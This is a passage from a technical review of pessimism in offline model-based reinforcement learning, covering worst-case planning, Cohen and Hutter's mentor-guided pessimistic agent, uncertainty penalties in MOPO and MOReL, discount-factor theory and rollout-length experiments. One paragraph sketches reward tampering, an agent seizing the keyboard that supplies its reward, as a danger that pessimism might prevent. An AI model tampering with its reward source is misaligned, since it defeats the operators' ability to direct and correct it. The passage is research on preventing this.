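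Worst-case planning works out that lowest return directly. The planner takes a set of models that might be true, finds each policy's worst return over the set, and picks the policy whose worst return is highest. For the walking robot, the set contains every environment whose next-state probabilities are within 0.01 of the model's. The worst of these makes the robot fall 1 per cent of the time, which happens to be the truth, so the worst-case return is 50.3 where the penalised return was 1. A planner that compares 50.3 with the 10 for standing still will walk. It has the same information as the penalised agent and is much less pessimistic, but it has to search the whole set for each policy it considers. (In this example its calculation is identical to lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9801.)

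The idea is older than either offline method. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, trace it to work from 2005 by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui, who planned for the worst transition probabilities within an error tolerance. Cohen and Hutter object that this work assumes the planner already knows every transition probability approximately, which would require it to have visited the failures it is supposed to avoid. They also report a 2003 finding by Gaskett that planning for the worst outcome of every action does more harm than good, so the choice of which possibilities to plan for matters a great deal.

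In offline learning, a designer can use the data to narrow the set of models. Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, start from a class of models that they assume contains the true one. Their algorithm, CPPO, implements pessimism with a constraint instead of a penalty on the reward. They prove that it can learn a policy as good as any that the dataset covers. A dataset covers a policy if nothing the policy does is vastly more common under that policy than in the data. The guarantee doesn't require the data to cover the best policy or include every failure.

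The assumption about the model class replaces the assumption about u. It is not obviously easier to meet, and Uehara and Sun acknowledge that researchers usually consider it stronger than the corresponding assumption for methods without a model. They also warn that in large problems the ratio that defines coverage can become so large that the guarantee is vacuous, and they derive tighter measures for environments with special structure. For cases where a penalty would be hard to construct, they offer a Bayesian method that repeatedly samples a model from the agent's beliefs and improves the policy a little inside it, with no explicit pessimism. Its guarantee is weaker because it holds on average over the prior beliefs, not in the worst case.

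### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

The most general of these constructions is an idealised agent that Cohen and Hutter designed to avoid dangers that nobody has specified. They don't assume that the environment ever returns to the same state. Their agent starts with a countable collection of world-models, each of which predicts the next observation and reward from the entire history so far. It assigns each model a prior probability and updates it by Bayes' rule. At every step, it takes the most probable models in order until their combined probability exceeds β, then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected return across those models. When β is close to 1, even quite improbable models can affect the choice of policy.

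An agent like this has little reason to try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter add a mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe. Before acting, the agent samples one world-model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs and computes the return the mentor would get in that world. If this exceeds the agent's worst-case return by more than a random positive margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses whenever the agent's worst-case return is zero.

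Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero. Both results hold only in the limit and give no rate of convergence. Some environments contain traps, mistakes from which no agent can recover, and these rule out the usual bounds on how much an agent loses while it learns.

Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. If the collection of world-models is rich enough to detect such an event, then as β approaches 1, the probability that the agent will never be the first to cause it also approaches 1. The mentor might still cause it.

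The proof uses a copy of the true world that is identical until the event happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Until the event happens, the two models predict everything the agent sees equally well, so the ratio between their probabilities never changes. If β is high enough, the copy stays in the set, and every plan that brings about the event has a worst-case return of zero. The agent then picks another plan, or hands over to the mentor if there is no other plan.

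The probability that this protection fails is at most (1−β)/w, where w is the prior probability of the altered copy. If w is one in a million, keeping this bound at or below 1 per cent requires a β of at least 0.99999999. At β = 0.95, the bound is below 1, and therefore informative, only if w is above 0.05. Each event has its own w, so a β high enough for one danger may be too low for another. Cohen and Hutter suggest that a long initial period under the mentor's control would help by in effect raising the starting probability of the true world.

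The discount factor doesn't appear in this bound because the altered copy gives zero reward forever after the event, which is worth zero at any discount factor. The protection therefore extends to catastrophes that nobody recognises until long after the action that made them inevitable.

By the same reasoning, the agent avoids harmless and beneficial novelties as well as disasters. It can still outdo its mentor by recombining familiar actions. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action that gives a reward of 1 and another that gives ½, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

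Cohen and Hutter also sketch, informally, how pessimism might stop an agent from tampering with the source of its reward. In one world-model, reward might be whatever number someone types at a keyboard, and in another it might reflect how satisfied the operators are. Seizing the keyboard scores well in the first and badly in the second, so an agent that plans for the worse of the two leaves it alone. They don't claim to have settled the matter, and they offer no tractable algorithm for a capable agent of this kind.

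### How far the penalty's guarantee reaches

Yu and colleagues' lower bound includes every future step, so harm that the model predicts lowers it, as it did for the Delayed harm plan in the four-plan example. Harm that the model fails to predict lowers the bound only through u, which has to be large at the step where the prediction first goes wrong.

If u is too far below the true error there, the bound fails. For the walking robot at γ = 0.99, an estimate of 0.004 where the true error is 0.01 gives a penalised return of 60.4, above the true return of 50.3. The bound holds until u drops to about half the true error, because c is much larger than it needs to be. At γ = 0.9, c is barely larger than needed, and an estimate 10 per cent too low breaks the bound.

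Setting u = 1 for every state and action is always admissible, because total variation distance can't exceed 1, but it doesn't prevent model exploitation. In a task that never ends, with γ = 0.99, it subtracts 99 from the reward at every step and 9,900 from every policy's return. The policies rank the same as they would with no penalty, so the agent exploits the model's errors freely even though the lower bound remains true. To prevent this, u must also be small where the model is accurate, so that the agent can reduce its penalty by staying there. The theorem includes this requirement through ε(π), which must be small for at least one good policy.

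An offline agent can't check either property outside its data, because it has nothing there to compare the model with. Yu and colleagues assume that an oracle provides an admissible u. In practice, they substitute the widest spread predicted by any network in the ensemble, which can be too large or too small. It can be too large when a transition is random but well covered by the data, since the theory requires no penalty if the model has learned the randomness correctly. It can be too small when the networks are confidently wrong, because they then predict narrow spreads.

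Yu and colleagues don't use λ = γc in practice either. On D4RL, they chose values of λ between 0.5 and 5 based on the resulting scores. These values aren't comparable with 99, because u is in different units in these experiments. Their rollouts on those tasks last only one or five steps before bootstrapping, whereas the theorem assumes that the agent finds the best policy for the full penalised return.

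The practical version of MOReL departs from its theory in the same way. Kidambi and colleagues call a state-action pair unknown when four models disagree about it by more than a threshold. The theory has an endless HALT state for unknown pairs, but the practical version ends the rollout with one large negative reward. In a test on Hopper, Kidambi and colleagues ended the episode with no extra penalty. The return in the pessimistic model stayed below the true return as long as the threshold was no higher than the largest disagreement in the dataset. With a threshold five times as high, the model's return was 3,246 and the true return was 3,028.

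## What the theory of shorter horizons proves and assumes

Unlike the uncertainty penalty, a shorter horizon needs no estimate of where the model is wrong. Most of the theory about shorter horizons concerns the discount factor, which is easier to analyse than a rollout that stops partway.

### Why a lower discount factor reduces overfitting

Jiang, Kulesza, Singh and Lewis (2015) gave the standard explanation in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. According to the summary in *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2022), the discount factor limits which policies could be optimal. At a discount factor of 0, only the immediate reward counts, so the same policy is best whatever the model predicts. As the discount factor rises, the model's predictions have more influence, and more policies could be optimal.

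The effect appears in a small environment with ten states and two actions per state. One action gives a reward between 0.99 and 1 in every state. The other action's reward is lower by 0.1 in the first state, 0.2 in the second, and so on up to 1 in the tenth. The agent knows these rewards but must learn from data where each action leads. Always taking the higher-reward action gives at least 0.99 per step, and no policy gets more than 1, so the best achievable values of two states differ by at most 0.01/(1−γ), whatever the transitions are. A model error can make the lower-reward action look best only if γ times that difference exceeds the reward lost by taking it.

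| Discount factor | Largest possible gain from a better next state | States where the worse-paid action could look best | Policies that could look best, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.19 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 9 | 512 |

With 512 equally good policies and independent model errors, the value of the policy that looks best is overestimated by about 3 standard deviations on average. With two policies, the overestimate is about 0.6 standard deviations. At γ = 0.9, the agent's choice no longer depends on the transitions, so model error can't affect its policy and no amount of data can improve it.

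### What the lower discount factor can cost

Suppose the designer judges the agent at an evaluation discount factor γe but has it plan with a lower guidance discount factor γ. Hu and colleagues restate a bound from Jiang and colleagues for rewards between 0 and r_max. Any policy's value at γe exceeds its value at γ by at most

(γe − γ)/((1 − γ)(1 − γe)) × r_max

The fraction equals 1/(1−γe) − 1/(1−γ), the difference between the two effective horizons. With γe = 0.99 and γ = 0.95, it is 0.04/(0.05 × 0.01) = 80, which is 100 minus 20. The largest possible return is 100 r_max, so under this bound the agent could lose up to four fifths of it.

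The short-sighted policy is also worth at most 80 less than the best policy at a discount factor of 0.99. The policy that is best at 0.99 is worth at most 80 more there than at 0.95. At 0.95, the short-sighted policy is worth at least as much as that policy, because the agent chose the one with the highest value at 0.95. Since no reward is negative, the short-sighted policy is worth at least as much at 0.99 as at 0.95.

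Hu and colleagues say that the bound is usually very loose in practice, but a large loss can occur in an ordinary environment. Suppose one plan earns 1 a step for 14 steps and then nothing, while another earns nothing for 14 steps and then 1 a step forever. An agent planning with γ = 0.95 values the plans at 10.2 and 9.8, so it takes the first. Evaluated at γ = 0.99, the plans are worth 13.1 and 86.9, so the agent loses about 74.

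At γ = 0.96 the agent would have chosen the second plan and lost nothing. Lowering the discount factor can therefore cause no loss until it passes some threshold, where the loss jumps. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, cite a related result that Blackwell proved in 1962: every finite environment has a threshold above which planning with any discount factor gives the best long-run average reward. That threshold depends on the true environment, which the agent doesn't know.

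Hu and colleagues combine this cost with the benefit in a bound for an offline method that already subtracts an uncertainty-based amount from its value estimates. They assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in features the designer knows. The loss is at most

E × r_max/(1−γ)² + r_max × (γe − γ)/((1 − γ)(1 − γe))

where E falls with the square root of the dataset size and rises when the data cover the best policy's behaviour poorly. E also contains a logarithm that depends slightly on γ, which the following arithmetic ignores.

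With γe = 0.99, the bound is smallest when the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) equals 1/(2E). If E is 0.025, the best effective horizon is 20 steps, which corresponds to γ = 0.95. Four times the original amount of data halves E and raises the best γ to 0.975, and 25 times the original amount raises it to 0.99. The bound therefore supports lowering γ when data are scarce and raising it as they accumulate. Its guarantee is weak, though, because at E = 0.025 and γ = 0.95 it allows a loss of 90 when the largest possible loss is 100.

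A lower discount factor keeps every later reward in the sum, so neither bound involves a value estimate at a cutoff. However, the bound from Jiang and colleagues assumes that the planner finds the exact best policy for the lower discount factor.

### Discounting as a pull towards zero

Amit and colleagues studied what a lower discount factor does when the agent learns a value function by bootstrapping. Temporal-difference learning, the standard method, moves the estimate V(s) in proportion to r + γV(s′) − V(s), where s′ is the next state. Simple algebra turns this expression into

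(γ/γe) × [(γe/γ)r + γeV(s′) − V(s) − ((γe − γ)/γ)V(s)]

The bracket contains the ordinary update at the full discount factor with two changes. It scales rewards up by about 4 per cent when γ drops from 0.99 to 0.95, and it adds a term that pulls V(s) towards zero in proportion to its size. A penalty of (γe − γ)/(2γ) times the square of V(s) would produce the same term, and the multiplier is 0.021 in this example. The factor in front of the bracket only slows learning by about 4 per cent. Amit and colleagues prove that the two procedures produce exactly the same sequence of estimates, whether or not the estimates are accurate.

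A lower discount factor pulls value estimates toward zero, so it raises negative estimates as well as lowering positive ones, whereas an uncertainty penalty only lowers estimates. Suppose a state has an estimated value of 50, a reward of 1 and a next state also worth 50. The update is +0.5 at the full discount factor of 0.99 and −1.5 at 0.95, so the estimate falls. If the values are −50 and the reward is −1, the update changes from −0.5 to +1.5, and the agent's estimate of a bad state rises.

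The two also act most strongly on different states. Amit and colleagues point out that, with a separate estimate for each state, the pull is weaker on states that occur less often in the data and absent for states that never occur. An uncertainty penalty should be heaviest on these rare and unseen states.

They therefore expected a lower discount factor to help less when the data are uneven, and their experiments supported this. They generated 1,000 random environments on a 4 × 4 grid and estimated the value of a fixed policy at γe = 0.99. Lower discount factors reduced the error most when data were scarce, when the data covered the states evenly, and when the agent moved slowly between different parts of the environment. An ordinary penalty on large parameters did about as well. On simulated robots, they limited a standard learner to at most 200,000 steps and repeated each setting 20 times.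 Values of γ around 0.99 worked best with 200,000 steps, and lower values generally worked better with fewer.

These experiments used no learned model, and in the robot tests the agent collected its own data. Offline datasets usually come from one or a few policies, so their coverage is likely to be uneven. Amit and colleagues found less benefit under that condition.

### The bound for short rollouts from real states

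Janner and colleagues derived a bound for short rollouts of k steps that start from real states. In their algorithm, MBPO (model-based policy optimization), a standard learner called soft actor-critic trains on the simulated steps.

Their bound depends on two errors. One is the model error m, the average total variation distance between the model's predictions and the truth on the states that the current policy visits. The other is the policy shift p, the largest total variation distance between the current policy's choice of action and that of the policy that collected the data. After combining two terms that add up neatly, the bound is

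true return ≥ return of the k-step rollouts − 2r_max × [γᵏp/(1−γ)² + km/(1−γ)]

The policy-shift term shrinks as k grows, because the rollouts start from states that the old policy reached and each simulated step under the current policy reduces the effect of that starting point. The model-error term grows linearly with k.

Another step is therefore worthwhile as long as m is below γᵏp, so the best k is above zero exactly when the model error is smaller than the policy shift. The table gives the best k for γ = 0.99 and p = 0.1.

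| Model error m | Best rollout length k |
|---|---|
| 0.1 or more | 0 |
| 0.09 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 69 |
| 0.01 | 230 |

Janner and colleagues first proved a more cautious version for an agent that knows the model's error only on its training data. That version replaces m with the error on the data plus 2p, to allow for the change of policy. The sum always exceeds p, so the best k is 0 even if the model is perfect on the data. They concede that, taken literally, this bound would rule out using the model.

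How useful the model is therefore depends on how fast its error grows as the policy changes. To measure this, Janner and colleagues trained a model on one policy's data, kept improving the policy, and recorded the model's error on each later version. If the error grows by c for each unit of policy shift p, the best rollout length k is above zero when the error on the original data is less than (1 − c)p. The cautious bound amounts to assuming that c is 2. In their measurements, the error grew more slowly when the model had more training data.

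An offline agent can't make this measurement, because it has no data from the later policies. It has to guess c, just as a penalised agent has to guess how large u should be away from the data.

The bound is also too loose to guarantee much. With p = 0.1 and m = 0.05, the best k is 69 and the deduction at that k is about 1,690 r_max, while no return can exceed 100 r_max. The bound is more useful for showing how the best k changes with the two errors.

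The bound also has no term for errors in the value function. In MBPO, soft actor-critic learns a value function that estimates the return after step k, which is most of the total return when rollouts are short. Applying the bound to MBPO therefore means assuming that this estimate is accurate.

### Rollouts too short to show what an action does

Fan and Ramadge (2020), in *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, object that this bound favours long rollouts when the model is nearly perfect, even though errors accumulate with length. This objection seems weak, since a nearly perfect model has little error to accumulate. Their stronger objection is that the proof suits random transitions, but Janner and colleagues ran their experiments in deterministic simulators, where total variation is at its maximum for any prediction error, however small.

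Fan and Ramadge give the rollout its own discount factor β, lower than γ, so its expected length is 1/(1−β). At γ = 0.99, their bound multiplies the average model error by 9,900 r_max for a full rollout, but by only 900 r_max for rollouts from real states with β = 0.9. The shorter rollouts also visit a somewhat different mix of states, which adds at most 10 r_max to the bound. The terms for policy shift remain, and one of them still grows with the square of the full effective horizon.

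In deterministic environments, error can be measured as a distance between states. Suppose the environment and policy together multiply a small error by 1.1 at each step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the discounted error is multiplied by 1.089 at each step, so its sum over all steps grows without limit. With the lower discount factor β = 0.9, it is multiplied by 0.99 and the sum is finite.

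Fan and Ramadge explain why setting β = 0 would be a mistake, even though almost every part of the bound that involves β gets smaller as β falls. In their example, a simulated robot's reward at each step is its speed minus the squared size of its action. With β = 0, each rollout contains only its starting state, so it introduces no model error. But the action can't change the speed the robot already has, so the best action is always zero and the robot never tries to move.

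The effect is gradual. Suppose that a push of size a lowers the current reward by a², adds a to the robot's speed from the next step on, and wears off by 10 per cent a step. At γ = 0.99 the best push is about 4.5. An agent that plans with β = 0.9 chooses a push of 2.4, one with β = 0.5 chooses 0.45, and one with β = 0 doesn't push.

This happens because Fan and Ramadge's bound multiplies the rollouts' return by (1−β)/(1−γ), as though the average reward per step would continue, instead of adding an estimate of the value of what follows. An agent that simulated a single step and then added an accurate value function would choose the full push of 4.5. Short rollouts therefore account for distant consequences only through the value function.

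### A lower discount factor as planning for the worst

Hu and colleagues prove that lowering the discount factor is a form of worst-case planning. They consider all environments that follow a learned model with probability 1 − ε at each step and otherwise move the agent to a state drawn from some arbitrary distribution. The policy with the best worst-case return over this set at discount factor γ is also the best policy in the unaltered model at discount factor (1 − ε)γ. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 corresponds to an ε of 1 − 0.95/0.99, or about 0.04, which is one such move about every 25 steps on average.

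The proof has four steps:

1. The worst throw always lands in the state with the lowest value. If W is the worst-case value, then W(s) is the highest value, over all actions, of r + γ(1−ε) × (average W of the next state) + γε × (lowest W).
2. Let V be the best achievable value in the unaltered model at discount factor (1−ε)γ. V(s) is the highest value, over all actions, of r + γ(1−ε) × (average V of the next state).
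3. Add the constant Δ = γε × (lowest V)/(1−γ) to V in every state. The result satisfies the equation for W.
4. That equation has only one solution, so W = V + Δ. Adding the same constant everywhere doesn't change which action is best.

For example, suppose an agent can stay in a good state for a reward of 1 per step or in a bad state for 0.25 per step. At γ = 0.95, these states have values of 20 and 5. Δ is 0.04 × 5/0.01 = 20, so their worst-case values at γ = 0.99 are 40 and 25. The 25 is easy to check, because an agent already in the worst state loses nothing when it is sent there. It collects 0.25 per step forever, which gives 0.25/0.01 = 25.

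The walking robot that falls 1 per cent of the time is a special case because a fallen robot earns nothing. The lowest value and Δ are therefore both zero, so planning for the worst gave the same answer as planning with a discount factor of 0.9801.

### What kind of caution this is

In this worst case, the throw is equally likely and equally bad whatever the agent does, so it adds the same constant to the value of every option and can't steer the agent away from any particular danger. Its only other effect is to lower the chance that the agent's plan will still be running when its later consequences arrive.

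As a result, the agent gives less weight to foreseeable harm. Suppose an action earns 1 now and leads to a loss of 5 after 50 steps, which the model predicts correctly. At γ = 0.99 the loss weighs 3.0, and the agent rejects the action. At γ = 0.95 it weighs 0.4, and the agent takes the action. In the worst-case reading, there is an 87 per cent chance that a throw interrupts the plan before the loss arrives. An agent with an accurate uncertainty penalty would still reject the action, as it rejected the Delayed harm plan in the four-plan example.

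The caution is also the same in every state. The agent allows for a 4 per cent chance of disaster on a step whether the data cover that step thousands of times or never. Hu and colleagues call the mechanism coarse for this reason and think its coarseness explains why a lower discount factor alone does worse than the best offline methods. They suggest adjusting the discount factor separately for each transition.

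The set of environments also excludes some small model errors. The true environment is in the set only if it gives each next state at least 1 − ε times the probability that the model gives it. The walking robot meets this condition with ε = 0.01. If a model is certain of a next state that never occurs, the true environment is outside the set for every ε below 1. A confident prediction of a reward that doesn't exist can be an error of this kind, and the agent in that example still chose Model error at a discount factor of 0.9.

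### Whether a lower discount factor is enough by itself

Hu and colleagues also give a performance guarantee for learning with a lower discount factor and no other safeguard. They set ε in proportion to one over the square root of the dataset size, so four times as much data halves ε. Halving ε from 0.04 to 0.02 raises the guidance discount factor from about 0.95 to 0.97. The dataset must be large enough to keep ε below 1 and must cover what the best policy does. The guarantee still weakens with the square of the effective horizon, like the guarantees for MOPO and MOReL.

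The algorithm in the proof chooses a separate discount reduction for each state and action, rather than using one lower discount factor everywhere. It picks the reductions that make the value estimates lowest, subject only to a limit on their average over the dataset. State-action pairs that never appear in the data don't count towards that average, so the algorithm can reduce their discount factor to zero, which is like stopping the rollout there and counting no later reward. Hu and colleagues describe the differences from a uniform discount factor as only technical, but these differences make the algorithm more cautious outside the data, which is the purpose of an uncertainty penalty. The proof doesn't show that a uniform discount factor would have the same guarantee.

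Their experiments, averaged over three runs, are encouraging but have a similar complication. To test a lower discount factor without other safeguards, they trained soft actor-critic offline with several value networks. On the HalfCheetah medium-replay data, the normalised score was 28.1 at γ = 0.95 and 0.6 at γ = 0.99. On a task where a simulated hand turns a pen, it was 97.1 at γ = 0.95 and 3.6 at γ = 0.99. But the agent in the pen task had 50 value networks, and the paper's introduction lists ensemble-based uncertainty among the conservative methods, so the lower discount factor may have worked only in combination with the ensemble.

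Another set of experiments shows that lowering γ can either hurt or help. Hu and colleagues trained TD3+BC, a model-free offline method that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions, on 50 medium-quality Walker2d trajectories. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.95 reduced the score from 62.0 to 52.2. After they added 100 fragments of random behaviour to the data, the score was 2.1 at 0.99 and 46.6 at 0.95.

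## Experiments that vary the penalty and the rollout length

The bounds on penalties and rollouts are too loose to use for setting the penalty weight λ or the rollout length, so researchers have mostly chosen both by experiment. The most informative experiments keep the learned model and the learning algorithm fixed and vary only the penalty or the rollout length. The main ones date from 2019 to 2021.

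### Removing the penalty or making it exact

In 2020 Yu and colleagues trained MOPO with four different penalties:

- no penalty
- their usual penalty, the widest spread that any network predicts
- a penalty for ensemble disagreement, the largest distance between one network's prediction and the average prediction
- a penalty equal to the model's true prediction error, which they obtained from the simulator.

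Two of the four tasks used ordinary D4RL datasets. The other two used recordings of simulated bodies running forwards, but rewarded different behaviour. HalfCheetah had to jump while running, and the Ant, a four-legged robot, had to run at 30 degrees to its recorded direction. A good policy for these tasks has to reach states that the data don't contain. The table gives raw returns over six runs, with standard deviations.

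| Penalty | HalfCheetah medium-replay | Walker2d medium-replay | HalfCheetah jumping | Ant at an angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,409 ± 429 | 1,421 ± 359 | −981 ± 5,625 | 19 ± 49 |
| Widest predicted spread | 6,406 ± 35 | 1,916 ± 611 | 4,017 ± 144 | 2,531 ± 137 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 6,449 ± 115 | 1,924 ± 752 | 3,577 ± 461 | 2,256 ± 288 |
| True model error | 6,984 ± 148 | Not available | 3,819 ± 136 | Not available |

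On the HalfCheetah medium-replay data, the penalty did not change the average, a normalised score of about 54 in the first three rows, but it made training more reliable. Without it, the standard deviation was about 12 times as large. On Walker2d, the penalty raised the return by about a third, but the variation between runs was as large as the gain. In the two tasks that required new behaviour, the agent learned reliably only with the penalty. Without it, the Ant earned almost nothing, and the jumping runs ranged from good to very poor.

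The penalty based on the true error raised the HalfCheetah medium-replay score to 58.5 but did slightly worse than the usual penalty on the jumping task. Yu and colleagues included it as an upper limit on their approach's performance, and they took the small gap as evidence that their own estimate was good enough. The jumping result suggests that the true-error penalty isn't a strict upper limit. In the theory, the ideal penalty is the effect of a wrong prediction on later return, but the true-error penalty measures only how far the predicted state is from the real one. A large, harmless error is therefore penalized more than a small one that makes the model miss a fall.

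Some of the protection came from the ensemble rather than the penalty. MBPO, which Yu and colleagues describe as essentially MOPO without the penalty, scored 5,598 on the HalfCheetah medium-replay data with an ensemble and 2,247 with a single network. On Walker2d the scores were 1,022 and 500. Both algorithms draw a network at random for each simulated step, so a plan that exploits one network's mistake tends to fail when another network makes the next prediction.

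These comparisons are noisy. MBPO should perform much like MOPO with no penalty, but on the jumping task MBPO averaged 2,971 over three runs, while MOPO without the penalty averaged −981 over six. Neither average is a good guide to a typical run.

Across the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets, MOPO's normalised score averaged 36.7 and MBPO's averaged 23.5. The two methods used the same rollout length on ten datasets, so most of that difference is attributable to the penalty. MOPO scored higher on every dataset except Hopper medium-expert, where it scored 23.7 and MBPO scored 56.0. In a later search, a much heavier penalty with much longer rollouts scored far higher on this dataset than either method had.

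Yu and colleagues used rollouts of one or five steps on D4RL, five on the jumping task and 25 on the Ant task. Their tests of the penalty therefore provide little evidence about the effect of rollout length.

### Short and long rollouts without a penalty

Janner and colleagues tested rollout length in 2019, using MBPO on Hopper with no penalty. The best schedule started with one-step rollouts and steadily lengthened them to 15 steps during training. Keeping the length at one step retained much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps gave worse results than shorter ones, although the model was still accurate enough at that length.

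In MBPO, a longer rollout mainly changes which states the agent trains on. It takes the agent further from the recorded states and into states that its own policy would reach. Rollout length works differently from a planner's horizon because the learner, soft actor-critic, updates its value function from one simulated transition at a time, however long the rollout was.

Janner and colleagues therefore also tested a method that uses the horizon in its more usual sense, training the value function on targets made of H simulated rewards followed by a bootstrapped estimate. A single simulated step was again surprisingly competitive. They also checked that the model was responsible for MBPO's faster learning. MBPO makes 20 to 40 learning updates for each real step, far more than usual, so they gave soft actor-critic a similar number of updates without any simulated data. Soft actor-critic learned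 only marginally faster than usual and remained well behind MBPO.

Two features of this test limit what it implies for offline learning. The agent kept collecting data, so its model improved during training, which is one reason to lengthen rollouts over time. The test also used Hopper, and Janner and colleagues warn that their models of the other environments were not necessarily as accurate, so a rollout length that works on Hopper may be too long elsewhere.

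### Tuning the penalty and the length together

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much better MOPO could do with other settings. They kept its networks and its learner and let a search choose four things for each dataset:

- which of six uncertainty estimates to use
- the weight λ, from 1 to 100
- the rollout length, from 1 to 50 steps
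- the number of models used to estimate uncertainty, from 1 to 15.

The search used Bayesian optimisation, which trains agents under a few settings, fits a statistical model to their scores, and uses that model to choose which settings to try next.

Tuning the four together makes sense because the best value of each depends on the others. For example, MOPO's penalty is a maximum over the networks, so adding networks to the ensemble can raise it but never lower it. A λ chosen for seven networks may be too large for 15. Average-based estimates change much less. One of these is the ensemble standard deviation, which combines the spread that each network predicts with the disagreement between networks.

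The table compares MOPO's original settings with the ones the search chose. The scores are averages over four runs of the same code.

| Dataset | MOPO: steps, λ | Score | Search: steps, λ | Search: estimate, models | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah random | 5, 0.5 | 32.7 | 12, 6.64 | Standard deviation, 10 | 31.7 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 5, 1 | 52.8 | 37, 0.96 | Variance, 11 | 58.0 |
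| HalfCheetah medium | 1, 1 | 46.5 | 6, 5.92 | Variance, 12 | 45.7 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 5, 1 | 67.6 | 5, 4.56 | Widest spread, 7 | 104.2 |
| Hopper random | 5, 1 | 4.2 | 47, 4.46 | Standard deviation, 6 | 12.1 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 5, 1 | 66.7 | 5, 5.90 | Widest spread, 7 | 90.8 |
| Hopper medium | 5, 5 | 17.3 | 42, 37.28 | Standard deviation, 7 | 69.3 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 5, 1 | 24.9 | 43, 39.08 | Widest spread, 12 | 105.8 |
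| Walker2d random | 1, 1 | 13.6 | 12, 0.21 | Variance, 10 | 21.7 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 1, 1 | 37.6 | 47, 2.48 | Standard deviation, 13 | 65.8 |
| Walker2d medium | 5, 5 | −0.1 | 14, 5.28 | Standard deviation, 8 | 79.7 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 1, 2 | 46.2 | 37, 0.99 | Standard deviation, 12 | 97.1 |

The search raised the average score from 34.2 to 65.2. The gain was statistically significant on nine of the twelve datasets, and the other three were all HalfCheetah datasets. The search chose longer rollouts than MOPO's on ten datasets, with at least 37 steps on six of them. Lu and colleagues concluded that much longer rollouts with larger penalties typically improve performance, contrary to the common wisdom at the time.

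The evidence is clearer for longer rollouts than for larger penalties. The same λ gives a different penalty when applied to a variance than to a standard deviation, so most of the weights in the table aren't comparable with MOPO's. They are comparable on the three datasets where the search kept MOPO's own estimate, and there λ rose from 1 to 4.56, 5.90 and 39.08. Lu and colleagues add that Hopper and Walker2d can favour higher weights even after allowing for the different sizes of the estimates. Three of the reported weights are inconsistent with the stated search range, because they fall below its lower limit of 1.

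Two rows, for the HalfCheetah medium-expert and Hopper medium-replay datasets, come close to a controlled test of the penalty weight λ. In both, the search changed only λ and kept MOPO's uncertainty estimate, five-step rollouts and seven models. The scores rose by 37 and 24 points, and the runs varied much less. MOPO's penalty had been too light on those datasets. Yu and colleagues had tried only λ values of 1 and 5 on most datasets, including these two, so a moderately different grid might have found some of this gain.

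No row changes only the rollout length. On Hopper medium-expert, the score rose from 24.9 to 105.8 when the rollouts became almost nine times as long, λ became 39 times as large and five more models contributed to the estimate. The table shows that long rollouts can work well with a suitable penalty, but not how much of the gain came from lengthening them.

Lu and colleagues explain the success of long rollouts by how errors arise along them. Averaged over 30,000 simulated rollouts, the error mostly grew with each step, as expected from theory. But within a single rollout it tended to come in spikes, after which the simulation often returned to accurate predictions or to familiar states. A penalty lets the rollout continue past a spike, so the agent still learns from the good steps that follow. Lu and colleagues suggest that this may favour penalising uncertain steps without stopping rollouts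 early, although they didn't build such a hybrid of MOPO and MOReL. Longer rollouts also give the agent more practice in states its own policy reaches. Experiments with a perfect model can separate this effect from that of model error.

### One setting for every dataset

Lu and colleagues also ran a more restricted test that used 20-step rollouts, ten models and the ensemble standard deviation as the uncertainty measure for every dataset. The standard deviation had tracked true model error best in their measurements. During training, the algorithm adjusted λ to bring the average penalty on the recorded steps towards 1. If u averaged 0.2 on the data, λ would settle near 5.

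This single setting scored 49.0 on average against MOPO's 34.2, even though Yu and colleagues had tuned MOPO separately for each dataset. Lu and colleagues based their choices on measurements in HalfCheetah and Hopper, so Walker2d was a partly independent test.

Setting λ automatically can correct some miscalibration. If the uncertainty estimate is ten times too small everywhere, the rule makes λ ten times larger, without any interaction with the real environment. But no single weight can correct an estimate that is too low only in unfamiliar states. The target also has to be chosen, and a target of 1 suits a task only if a typical step earns rewards of about that size.

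The 43 per cent gain is therefore good evidence for the combined changes but not for any one of them, because the single setting changed the uncertainty estimate, the number of models, the way of choosing λ and the rollout length all at once.

### A longer planning horizon

Recent work has also varied the horizon of a planner that acts in the environment. *HaM-World* (2026) presents a learned model whose internal state takes some of its structure from classical mechanics. At each real step, the planner draws 128 candidate action sequences, scores each by six steps of predicted reward plus a value estimate, without an uncertainty penalty, and draws new candidates around the best ones. After six rounds, it carries out one action and starts again.

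On three of the four tasks in the comparison, return fell once the planning horizon went beyond 6 to 14 steps, and planning took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long. A short plan has less of a disadvantage here because the agent replans from a real observation at every step.

*HaM-World*'s prediction errors help to explain the limit. Between three and seven steps ahead, its error grew by a factor of 2.3 to 3.5, depending on the task. The comparison model, TD-MPC2, had a higher error at three steps, but that error grew by less than 5 per cent over the same range. By 20 steps, *HaM-World* had the larger error on all four tasks. It was trained on sequences of only eight steps, so a 20-step plan relies on predictions much further ahead than any it made in training.

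Model error may not explain all of the return lost with longer plans. A longer plan contains more actions to choose, so a planner that still draws 128 candidates searches the possible plans less thoroughly. That could lower the return even with a perfect model.

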